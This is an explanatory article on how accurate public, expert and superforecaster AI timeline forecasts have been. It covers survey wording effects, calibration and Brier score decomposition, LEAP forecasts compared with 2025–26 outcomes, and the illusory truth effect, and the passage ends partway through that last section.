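# Public beliefs about AI timelines: how accurate they are, and whether forecasting tournaments correct them

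## What a timeline belief is and how its accuracy is measured

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as driving a taxi in any city or doing every job that people now do. Researchers collect these beliefs through surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published AI research for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and other researchers have asked ordinary adults similar questions. Forecasts also come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people forecast the same questions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Whether the public's timelines are accurate, and whether tournaments make them more accurate, depends on what "accurate" means for an uncertain belief about a single future date.

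### What people forecast, and who they are

A milestone must be an event or a score that AI either has or has not reached by a given date. The easiest milestones to check are scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects.

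METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in human working time instead. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled people to do each task, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, and the model is typically several times faster. Because the tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours.

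The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the figures for 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. An update published that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the best recent models' time horizon at about a working week.

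"AGI", artificial general intelligence, has no single definition, so a predicted date for it means little without a stated definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Only the second definition requires machines that can do physical jobs such as wiring a house.

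Questions that mean nearly the same thing can produce very different dates. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which was defined in terms of all tasks, by 2047. They gave a 50% chance that machines could take over all *occupations* by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about seventy years. One possibility they raise is that the occupations question came after several about particular jobs, and that thinking about jobs such as surgeon and truck driver made automation seem slower.

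Most comparisons include the public, experts and superforecasters. The public, or lay respondents, are surveyed without being selected for knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting. Experts are selected for their work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest ongoing comparison, usually known as LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists alongside the other two groups. Superforecasters are selected for their forecasting record. As Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains, they either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or earned a certificate from the company Good Judgment. Those contests were mostly about geopolitics, so being a superforecaster doesn't prove skill at forecasting AI.

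Volunteers who answer open online surveys fit none of these groups, and they should not be treated as a sample of the public. Of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

### Three ways to state a timeline

People can state a timeline as a median year (the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not), as a probability by a given date, or as a range, commonly from the 25th to the 75th percentile. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) treats a timeline as a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. All three formats describe points on this curve. The median is the point where it crosses 50%, and a range marks two more points. The curve can never fall from one year to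 the next.

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI in all three forms. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If these were one person's answers, that person's overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be 40% rather than 50%, because the 2050 median applies only to the 80% of cases where AGI arrives this century. The person would reach even odds some time between 2050 and 2065.

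One person's answers can also contradict each other. Someone who says AGI will "probably come around 2040" and later gives it a 30% chance by 2050 is being inconsistent, because the chance that AGI has arrived can't be lower by a later date. Surveys rarely reveal this in individuals, because they usually ask each respondent only one form of the question, but they do reveal a similar inconsistency between groups. Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents in half, giving one group fixed years and asking for probabilities, and giving the other fixed probabilities and asking for years. The two groups should have held similar beliefs, but the first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

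The public's answers also vary with the wording of the question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults in May 2024 when AI would have subjective experience, meaning feelings and perceptions of its own. The median answer was 60% when the question asked for the probability by 2100, but 2075 when it asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%. When the researchers fitted a full curve to each person's answers, the medians of those curves did not differ significantly between the wordings, so the inconsistency may be mostly in the high probabilities and distant dates. A likely cause is that respondents naming years could not answer "never". When the survey asked separately for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, the public's median answer was 25%, which rules out a 90% chance by any year.

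Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate answers, as both *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and Grace and colleagues say. A change in the public's timeline between two surveys is therefore meaningful only if both surveys used the same wording.

### Four ways to be right or wrong

In this invented example, four people forecast whether AI will reach each of twenty milestones by a deadline. Ten look easy and ten look hard. By the deadline, AI has reached seven of the easy ones and three of the hard ones.

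| Forecaster | Easy ten (7 reached) | Hard ten (3 reached) | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% each | 50% each | calibrated, no discrimination | 0.25 |
| Omar | 70% each | 30% each | calibrated, discriminates | 0.21 |
| Lena | 50% each | 10% each | discriminates, biased low | 0.25 |
| Piet | 90% each | 10% each | discriminates, overconfident | 0.25 |

Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the things to which they give a 70% probability happen. Omar is well calibrated, and so is Ruth, who said 50% for twenty milestones and saw ten of them reached. But Ruth's forecasts would be useless for planning because they lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

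Lena and Piet can both tell the easy list from the hard one, but each misses the true frequency by 20 points on both lists. Lena underestimated what AI would do on both lists, which is bias. Piet was too high on the easy list and too low on the hard one. Piet's errors cancel on average, but they show overconfidence, which here means giving probabilities too close to 0 and 100%.

A forecaster who is overconfident about dates gives ranges that are too narrow. About half of all outcomes should fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, so if only two in ten do, the ranges should be wider. A biased forecaster gives medians that are too late, or too early, far more often than not. A person can easily have both faults. Shifting the whole distribution earlier or later corrects the bias, but correcting the overconfidence also requires widening the ranges.

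### The Brier score

The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probabilities. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its average over many questions runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time). The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

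Omar gives a 70% probability to each of the ten easy questions. Seven of the events happen, and each adds $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ to the total. Three do not, and each adds $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. The total is $0.63 + 1.47 = 2.10$, and the average is 0.21. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The gap looks tiny given that Omar got the frequency exactly right, but scores in this range are normal when the questions are hard.

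One number cannot show why a forecaster did badly, so statisticians split it. The algebra is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. Put together all the forecasts that share a probability $p_k$. Let $w_k$ be their share of the total, $q_k$ the fraction of them that came true, and $\bar y$ the fraction of all events that happened, known as the base rate. The average score within one such group is

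$$q_k(p_k-1)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first piece is the squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The second is the doubt that remains even when the forecaster has the frequency right. Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second piece gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

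*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits the split to Murphy, in 1973, and uses nearly the same names. Many papers call the middle term "resolution", which is confusing because forecasters also use that word for the settling of a question. The last term depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that this term equals the score of someone who always states the base rate, so a forecaster beats that score only when discrimination exceeds miscalibration.

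In the table, half the milestones came true, so base-rate uncertainty is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Omar's miscalibration is zero and his discrimination is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so his score is $0.25 - 0.04 = 0.21$. Lena and Piet discriminate as well as Omar, but each has 0.04 of miscalibration, which cancels the benefit. Both know something about AI, yet they score the same as Ruth, who knows nothing. The score also doesn't distinguish Lena from Piet, because squaring a gap removes its direction. Comparing their average forecasts with the 50% base rate does, since Lena's average is 30% and Piet's is 50%.

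The split also shows why a Brier score means little without the questions behind it. Omar again scores 0.21 on the easy ten alone, but he gave all ten the same probability, so his forecasts there show no discrimination. The base rate for those questions is 70%, which makes the base-rate uncertainty $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Comparisons between people are fair only when they answered the same questions.

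### Why calibration is hard to establish for AI

Weather forecasters can check their calibration against daily outcomes, but AI timelines offer far fewer outcomes to check. The largest tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 had resolved, and those covered renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The next batch resolves in 2030. So far, the differences in accuracy between the groups of participants are not statistically significant.

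Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. Ten outcomes are therefore too few to distinguish this person from someone who should have said 50%.

AI milestones are usually related. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability, so a model that does better on one tends to do better on the others. If a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance and AI reaches all ten, the correlation between them affects how badly this reflects on the forecasts. If the milestones were independent, the forecasts would imply about a one in ten million chance of reaching all ten, so the result would be strong evidence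 that they were too low. If all ten depend entirely on the same breakthrough, the chance is one in five. Even with a correlation of only 0.5 between each pair, twenty milestones provide about as much information about the true frequency as two independent ones. A run of surprises in one direction is therefore still evidence of bias, but weaker evidence than the number of surprises suggests.

A single event cannot refute a 20% forecast, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, discuss four outlets that put Hillary Clinton's chances at 72%, 91%, 98% and 99% on election day. Clinton lost, but calibrated 72% forecasts are wrong 28% of the time, so her loss could not show that the 72% figure was mistaken. Crane and Martin conclude that nobody should judge a forecasting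 method by whether it "worked" on one occasion. That goes a little too far, because the result was 28 times as probable on the 72% forecast as on the 99% one, which is a good reason to trust the outlet that said 99% less than the one that said 72%. In general, an event is much stronger evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance than against one who gave it 20%.

Sometimes it is not clear what the outcome was. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March a new model's horizon had been estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval, for a single model, was wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles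 for the end of the year. The working week (roughly 40 hours) that Faisal reports for November would be at the top of Cotra's range, but it is based on a different set of tasks.

### A group's median and its members

News stories about timelines usually report a group's median, but the accuracy of the median doesn't show whether the group's members are well calibrated. Suppose a hundred people all give a median of 2035 for some milestone, with a range from 2028 to 2045, and AI reaches it in 2030. The group's median was five years late, but the date fell inside everyone's range, so the error doesn't show that anyone was badly calibrated. Now suppose instead that fifty people are sure it will happen between 2025 and 2027 and fifty are sure it will happen between 2033 and 2035. Their median of 2030 is exactly right, but all hundred were overconfident, because the date fell outside the range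 each of them was sure of.

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Medians do well because errors in opposite directions cancel, but they don't remove errors that everyone shares. Volunteers studied by Epoch AI gave a median forecast of 40% for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

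Disagreement between people is also easily mistaken for uncertainty within them. "A 25% chance by 2039" describes one person's uncertainty, while "a quarter of respondents expect it by 2039" describes a spread of opinion among people who might each be certain. The public's answers vary widely. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median year for even odds of AI with subjective experience was 2050, but the mean was 2179 because some people named dates many centuries away. A survey that asks each respondent for a single year can show that the public's median is too late, but it can't show overconfidence because no respondent has given a range.

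## What the public has expected of AI and what happened

In 2018 ordinary Americans expected very capable AI decades sooner than AI researchers did. By 2025 members of the American public were forecasting less AI progress than experts on most questions. Much of this change probably comes from differences in the questions. The surveys covered such different things, in such different ways, that we can't conclude from them that the public lost faith in AI during the years when it improved fastest.

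### Short timelines in 2018

*High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". These tasks included answering the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent hears, but not those that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. After reading this definition, respondents gave the probability that someone would build such machines within 10, 20 and 50 years.

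The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these answers with those of AI researchers, the survey team fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had done with researchers' answers from 2016. The public's average curve crossed 50% in 2026, and the researchers' crossed it in 2061.

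Near the end of 2026, machines still can't do most physical jobs as well as people can, so the milestone hasn't been reached. This is only weak evidence against a forecast of even odds, and the forecast of a 54% chance by 2028 has two years left.

It is less clear how far the 54% reflects real beliefs, because people who have no idea may answer "fifty-fifty". But respondents gave higher probabilities for later dates, and their answers for 2028 varied widely, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 70% or more. Technical education made little difference to the near-term answers. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering had a median of 50% for 2028.

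Part of the gap with the researchers must come from the definitions. The researchers had considered machines that beat human workers at every task, and more cheaply, which is a much stricter definition than beating the median person at almost every task. The survey team doubted that this could explain a 35-year gap. They pointed to a pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which the median American gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027. They describe the pilot as using the researchers' definition, but the wording they reproduce is looser, referring to systems that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". The pilot therefore shows that Americans gave a short timeline for a second loosely defined milestone, but not what they would have said about the strict one.

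A survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which *High-level machine intelligence* also cites, is better evidence that lay people expected such machines sooner than experts did. The median AI expert gave even odds of having them by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave even odds by 2039. But people who read articles about AI are hardly typical of the public, and the 22-year gap is smaller than the 35-year one.

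### Why most Swedes answered "never"

The survey with the best sample produced almost the opposite result. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, first online and then with a paper questionnaire. They received 1,026 completed surveys, a response rate of about 25%. People interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, but the respondents are still much closer to a cross-section of the country than a panel of paid volunteers would be.

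When asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, 71.6% of those who answered chose "will not". About 13% expected it within ten years.

The 28% who did expect this kind of AI gave a median answer of 11 to 15 years away, or roughly 2035 to 2039. The paper's abstract says it is projected "beyond 20 years", but only 5.4% of respondents chose that option, fewer than chose 6 to 10 years. Almost all the scepticism in the Swedish result comes from people who said it would never happen.

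The Swedish figure is far lower than the American median of an 88% chance by 2068. Country and year may account for some of the gap, but the wording of the questions is a more obvious explanation. The Swedes were asked about machines doing every type of *job*, whereas the Americans were asked about almost all *tasks*. Grace and colleagues had found that a similar change of wording moved AI researchers' own dates by about seventy years, and Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that asking about jobs may have made their respondents more sceptical.

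The other reason is the yes-or-no format. Suppose every adult in Sweden thought there was a 40% chance that AI would some day do all jobs. They would all sensibly tick "will not", and the survey would report that 100% of Swedes expect it never to happen. The 71.6% is the share of people who thought the milestone less likely than not, and it can't be turned into a probability. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the chance of "never", the median answer was 25%. Their question was about a different milestone, subjective experience, but the result suggests that few people are as certain as a "will not" answer implies.

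The answers also depended on what each question brought to mind. About 34% of Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while 28% expected machines able to do every job. At least one respondent in twenty therefore expected the first but not the second. Those two answers can be consistent, since a superintelligent machine might lack the physical skill for some jobs, but these respondents probably weren't drawing on one settled view of how AI will develop. The Swedes were not sceptical of AI in general, as 57% expected it to bring major medical breakthroughs within ten years.

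We can't learn much about accuracy from any of these questions. Nobody can settle the Swedish one for decades, and people could still argue over the American one in 2028 because it doesn't specify a test or who would judge the result.

### Two studies with checkable questions

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to avoid this. Since June 2025 it has sent panellists five or six questions roughly every month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the procedure. Panellists read some background, any past values of the quantity they are forecasting, and the rule the organisers will use to settle the question. For something like a benchmark score, they usually give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles for several future dates, and they write down their reasons. They all get a fee for taking part, plus accuracy prizes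 calculated with proper scoring rules.

The first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For the public group, the organisers first invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in the institute's earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a website where people answer surveys for money. They chose people who had stayed engaged through demanding projects lasting several weeks, so the initial group was not a random sample. Those who replied included few Republicans over 50 and few people whose education ended at high school, so the organisers recruited more of both. They then weighted the answers to match the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and political party.

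The forecasts of LEAP's public sample are probably better informed than most Americans' beliefs, though nobody knows by how much. The median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, for a basic fee of $8, with the relevant facts on the screen. Members are also more interested in forecasting than the average American, and weighting the sample by age and politics doesn't correct for that.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports no sign that carelessness lowered the public's forecasts of AI progress. Some members of the public may click through without thinking or misunderstand the question, which could create a gap between their forecasts and the experts'. To check this, the organisers compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had forecast inaccurately. If carelessness were lowering the forecasts, the inaccurate group should have expected less progress,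 but the organisers found no systematic difference in either direction.

This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the organisers had selected nearly everyone in the sample for diligence, so the check mostly compares diligent people with each other. The check also doesn't test whether the public knows less about AI than the experts do, which remains the most natural explanation for the gap.

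The public did expect less AI progress than the experts, but the gap was modest and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. The organisers compared the groups on 68 forecasts, drawn from 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, more on 21%, and about the same on the rest. Leaving aside ties, a randomly chosen expert would forecast more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

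Members of the public also gave narrower ranges than experts, at least on some questions. Asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030, the typical member of the public gave a median of 12% and a range of 5% to 20%, while the typical expert gave a median of 20% and a range of 8% to 35%. Across all such questions, individuals' own uncertainty made up 37% of the total variation in the public's forecasts and 49% in the experts'. If the public's medians turn out too low, these narrow ranges will make the errors worse.

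Some of the same researchers also surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the economy between October 2025 and February 2026 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The public group again came from CloudResearch Connect, but this time its answers were not weighted, so they may not represent the wider public. The survey took participants eight hours on average, which probably deterred less committed people.

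### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares forecasts from LEAP and from Karger and colleagues with outcomes so far. Most of the outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a writer on AI who is also a LEAP panellist. Forecasts are group medians unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the sources cited here give no figure for that group.

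| Quantity or event | Public | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 50% by end of 2030 | 75% by end of 2030 | — | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | average below 23% for 2026 | 14% for 2026, 33% for 2030 | average below 23% for 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 10% in 2030 | 18% in 2030 | — | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
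| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | — | — | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | similar to experts | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | similar to experts | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
| US GDP growth, yearly average for 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.5% (economists) | 2.5% | no large effect of AI by October 2026 |
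| US labour force participation at start of 2030 | 62.0% | 61.0% (economists) | 62.0% | 62% in February 2026 |

The forecasts missed most clearly on the FrontierMath benchmark. When LEAP's panellists made their forecasts in the summer of 2025, they saw that AI's best score was 19%. The public's median forecast for the end of 2030 was 50%, and AI passed it more than four years early. Only 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more for that date. The experts did only somewhat better. Their median was 75%, which AI also passed more than four years early, and only 23% of them expected 90% or more.

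Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, also rose faster than forecast. Todd had forecast a best score of 23% for the end of 2026, and describes this as well above the average forecasts of the public, the experts and the superforecasters. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that an OpenAI model scored 33%, the experts' median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025.

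This benchmark deserves less weight than FrontierMath, however. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. The reader added that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. A jump from one problem to five looks much larger when it is reported as a percentage.

The forecast for work hours was also too low, but probably because the panellists were given a low starting figure rather than because they underestimated growth. Todd notes that most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work hours at the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. LEAP had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study whose estimate for November 2024 was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. The middle of that range is 4.1%. If 4.1% is right, AI use grew by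 about 40%, while the panellists had expected it to double from the figure they saw.

It is also too early to tell whether the public's forecast of 10% for 2030 or the experts' forecast of 18% will be more accurate. The share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% to 5.7% in 13 months, or about one and a half percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 13% at the end of 2030, a little closer to the public's forecast than to the experts'. The experts' forecast will be closer if growth speeds up enough, and growth often does speed up when a technology spreads. The starting value is uncertain enough to make this calculation unreliable.

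The superforecasters underestimated revenue, but by a small margin compared with their errors on the benchmarks. Actual revenue passed their year-end figure about six months early. Todd gives no public forecast for this question. Epoch AI's volunteers had underestimated revenue by more a year earlier.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was a 10% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and that the public's answers were largely similar. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the unsolved problems, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer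 checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

One surprise doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong. Some of the low probabilities also partly reflected the prize's waiting period, not just doubts about AI. Many sceptical panellists pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and concluded that the 2027 and 2030 deadlines were almost impossible to meet whatever AI could do. But the experts still gave only 60% for 2040, when the waiting period would hardly matter.

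More generally, early results like these will contain too many underestimates, even if overestimates are just as common, because forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong before their deadline. If a group forecasts 50% by 2030 and AI reaches 94% in 2026, it is already clear that the forecast was too low. If the group had forecast 99% and progress had stalled, nobody could be sure it was wrong until the end of 2030. Overestimates do turn up among questions whose deadline has arrived. Epoch AI found that its volunteers' median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 81%.

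This bias in timing can explain why there are many early misses, but not why they are so large. The median expert expected the figure to reach 75% after five and a half years, but it rose from 19% to 94% in little over a year.

### Is the public simply too slow?

In Todd's review, superforecasters underestimated recent progress most, "as did the general public", and AI experts did somewhat better than both. The evidence supports this claim for mathematics and programming benchmarks, but the claim is too simple as a description of the public's beliefs about AI in general.

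Respondents to the 2018 survey gave such early dates that, if they were wrong, they probably expected AI too soon. They may have had no real view and given a vague answer to a vague question. But if that is a reason to discount their answers, it is also a reason to discount the Swedish "never", so neither survey shows that the public expects AI to arrive later than it does.

Even in LEAP, the public sometimes expected things to happen sooner than the experts did. In the survey that closed in December 2025, panellists forecast when three companies with five or fewer employees would each have reported a valuation of $10 billion or more. The public's median was the end of 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were also more cautious than the public about driverless cars, with a median for 2030 of 8% compared with the public's 12%. The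 public put slightly more weight than the experts did on a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute later revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found a flaw in how that question was framed.

Panellists estimated what share of the sales revenue from recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2027, the public's median was 2.5%, above the experts' 1.6%. For 2040, it was 15%, well below the experts' 25%. The public expected the share to grow sixfold in those 13 years, and the experts expected it to grow almost sixteenfold. One question can't establish a general rule, but people who think this way would appear to overestimate AI's near-term progress or underestimate its long-term progress, depending on which year a survey asked about.

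In 2026, the public still expected slower progress than experts did. In LEAP's April and May survey, the public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts.

The public's economic forecasts have held up so far. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median member of the public expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% a year from 2025 to 2029, the same as its average over the five years to 2025. The public also expected 62.0% of adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030, slightly down from 62.6% in January 2025. Todd, who emphasizes how much everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it had had no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. The share of adults working or looking for work had already fallen to 62% by February 2026, almost four years before the forecast date,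 but economists expected it to fall regardless of AI as the population ages.

Three years of the forecast period remain, so these forecasts could still prove wrong. They also match what someone would predict by copying the latest figure from the historical data, which participants could see. That method works well for quantities that barely change, like GDP growth, but very badly for quantities that change fast, like benchmark scores. The public may have been right about the economy and wrong about mathematics because it used this method for both.

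Some evidence goes against this explanation, and also against the suspicion that the public expected little economic change only because it expected little from AI. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the "moderate" one, AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and in the "rapid" one it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the public gave the moderate scenario a 41% chance and the rapid one 18%, while the economists gave them 47% and 14%. So the two groups expected about the same amount of progress, and the public thought the rapid scenario slightly more likely than the economists did.

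When members of the public assumed the rapid scenario would happen, their median forecast for yearly growth in 2025–29 rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. Their median for the late 2040s reached 4.5%, one point above the economists'. They thought powerful AI was fairly unlikely to arrive by 2030, but expected it to have a noticeable, though not explosive, effect on the economy if it did. In their written explanations for expecting modest growth despite strong AI, the economists mostly cited the history of electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to show up in productivity figures. The public's medians are consistent with the same idea, though most respondents may not have had it in mind.

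### How far the experts erred in the same direction

Experts also underestimated AI progress, so telling people what experts think would not have been enough to correct their timelines. On FrontierMath, the public's forecast for 2030 is 44 points below what AI achieved in 2026. Adopting the experts' median would have helped, but it would still have left people 19 points too low.

Experts did much worse on questions about open mathematical problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the prize problems. One LEAP expert quoted this remark as a reason for a low forecast. The Riemann hypothesis was solved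 17 months after the remark. The public can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing this, since AI researchers and the institute that awards the prizes didn't foresee it either.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) both underestimated AI progress, but both groups were substantially more accurate overall than a sample of educated members of the public.

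The main exception is the people who run AI companies. Todd argues that they were the only group to err on the optimistic side, and only slightly, so someone who expected their six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done well. This is fair for software and mathematics, but generous overall. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, a claim too vague to score. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That forecast can be checked, and the period it covers runs until 2030. So far the labour market looks much more like the one the public expected.

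## How repeated exposure to a prediction affects belief in it

People can hear the same prediction about AI many times, for example when an executive says that AI will do most office work within two years, dozens of outlets report it, and the executive repeats it a month later. Psychologists use the term "illusory truth effect" for their finding that people tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true. If this effect applies to predictions about AI, the public's timelines may depend partly on which dates people have heard most often, not only on the reasons behind those dates.

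### The standard experiment

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe the usual design. Participants first read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", and asked people to rate how interesting each statement was. After a delay of minutes to weeks, participants rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. Researchers usually rotate the statements so that each is old for some participants and new for others. If the old ones are rated truer on average, the cause must be the earlier exposure, not the statements themselves.

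The leading explanation is fluency, or how easily people process a statement. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from. Experiments support this account by showing that, even without repetition, people rate statements as truer when the type is easy to read. The effect reverses when experimenters train participants to associate ease with falsehood.

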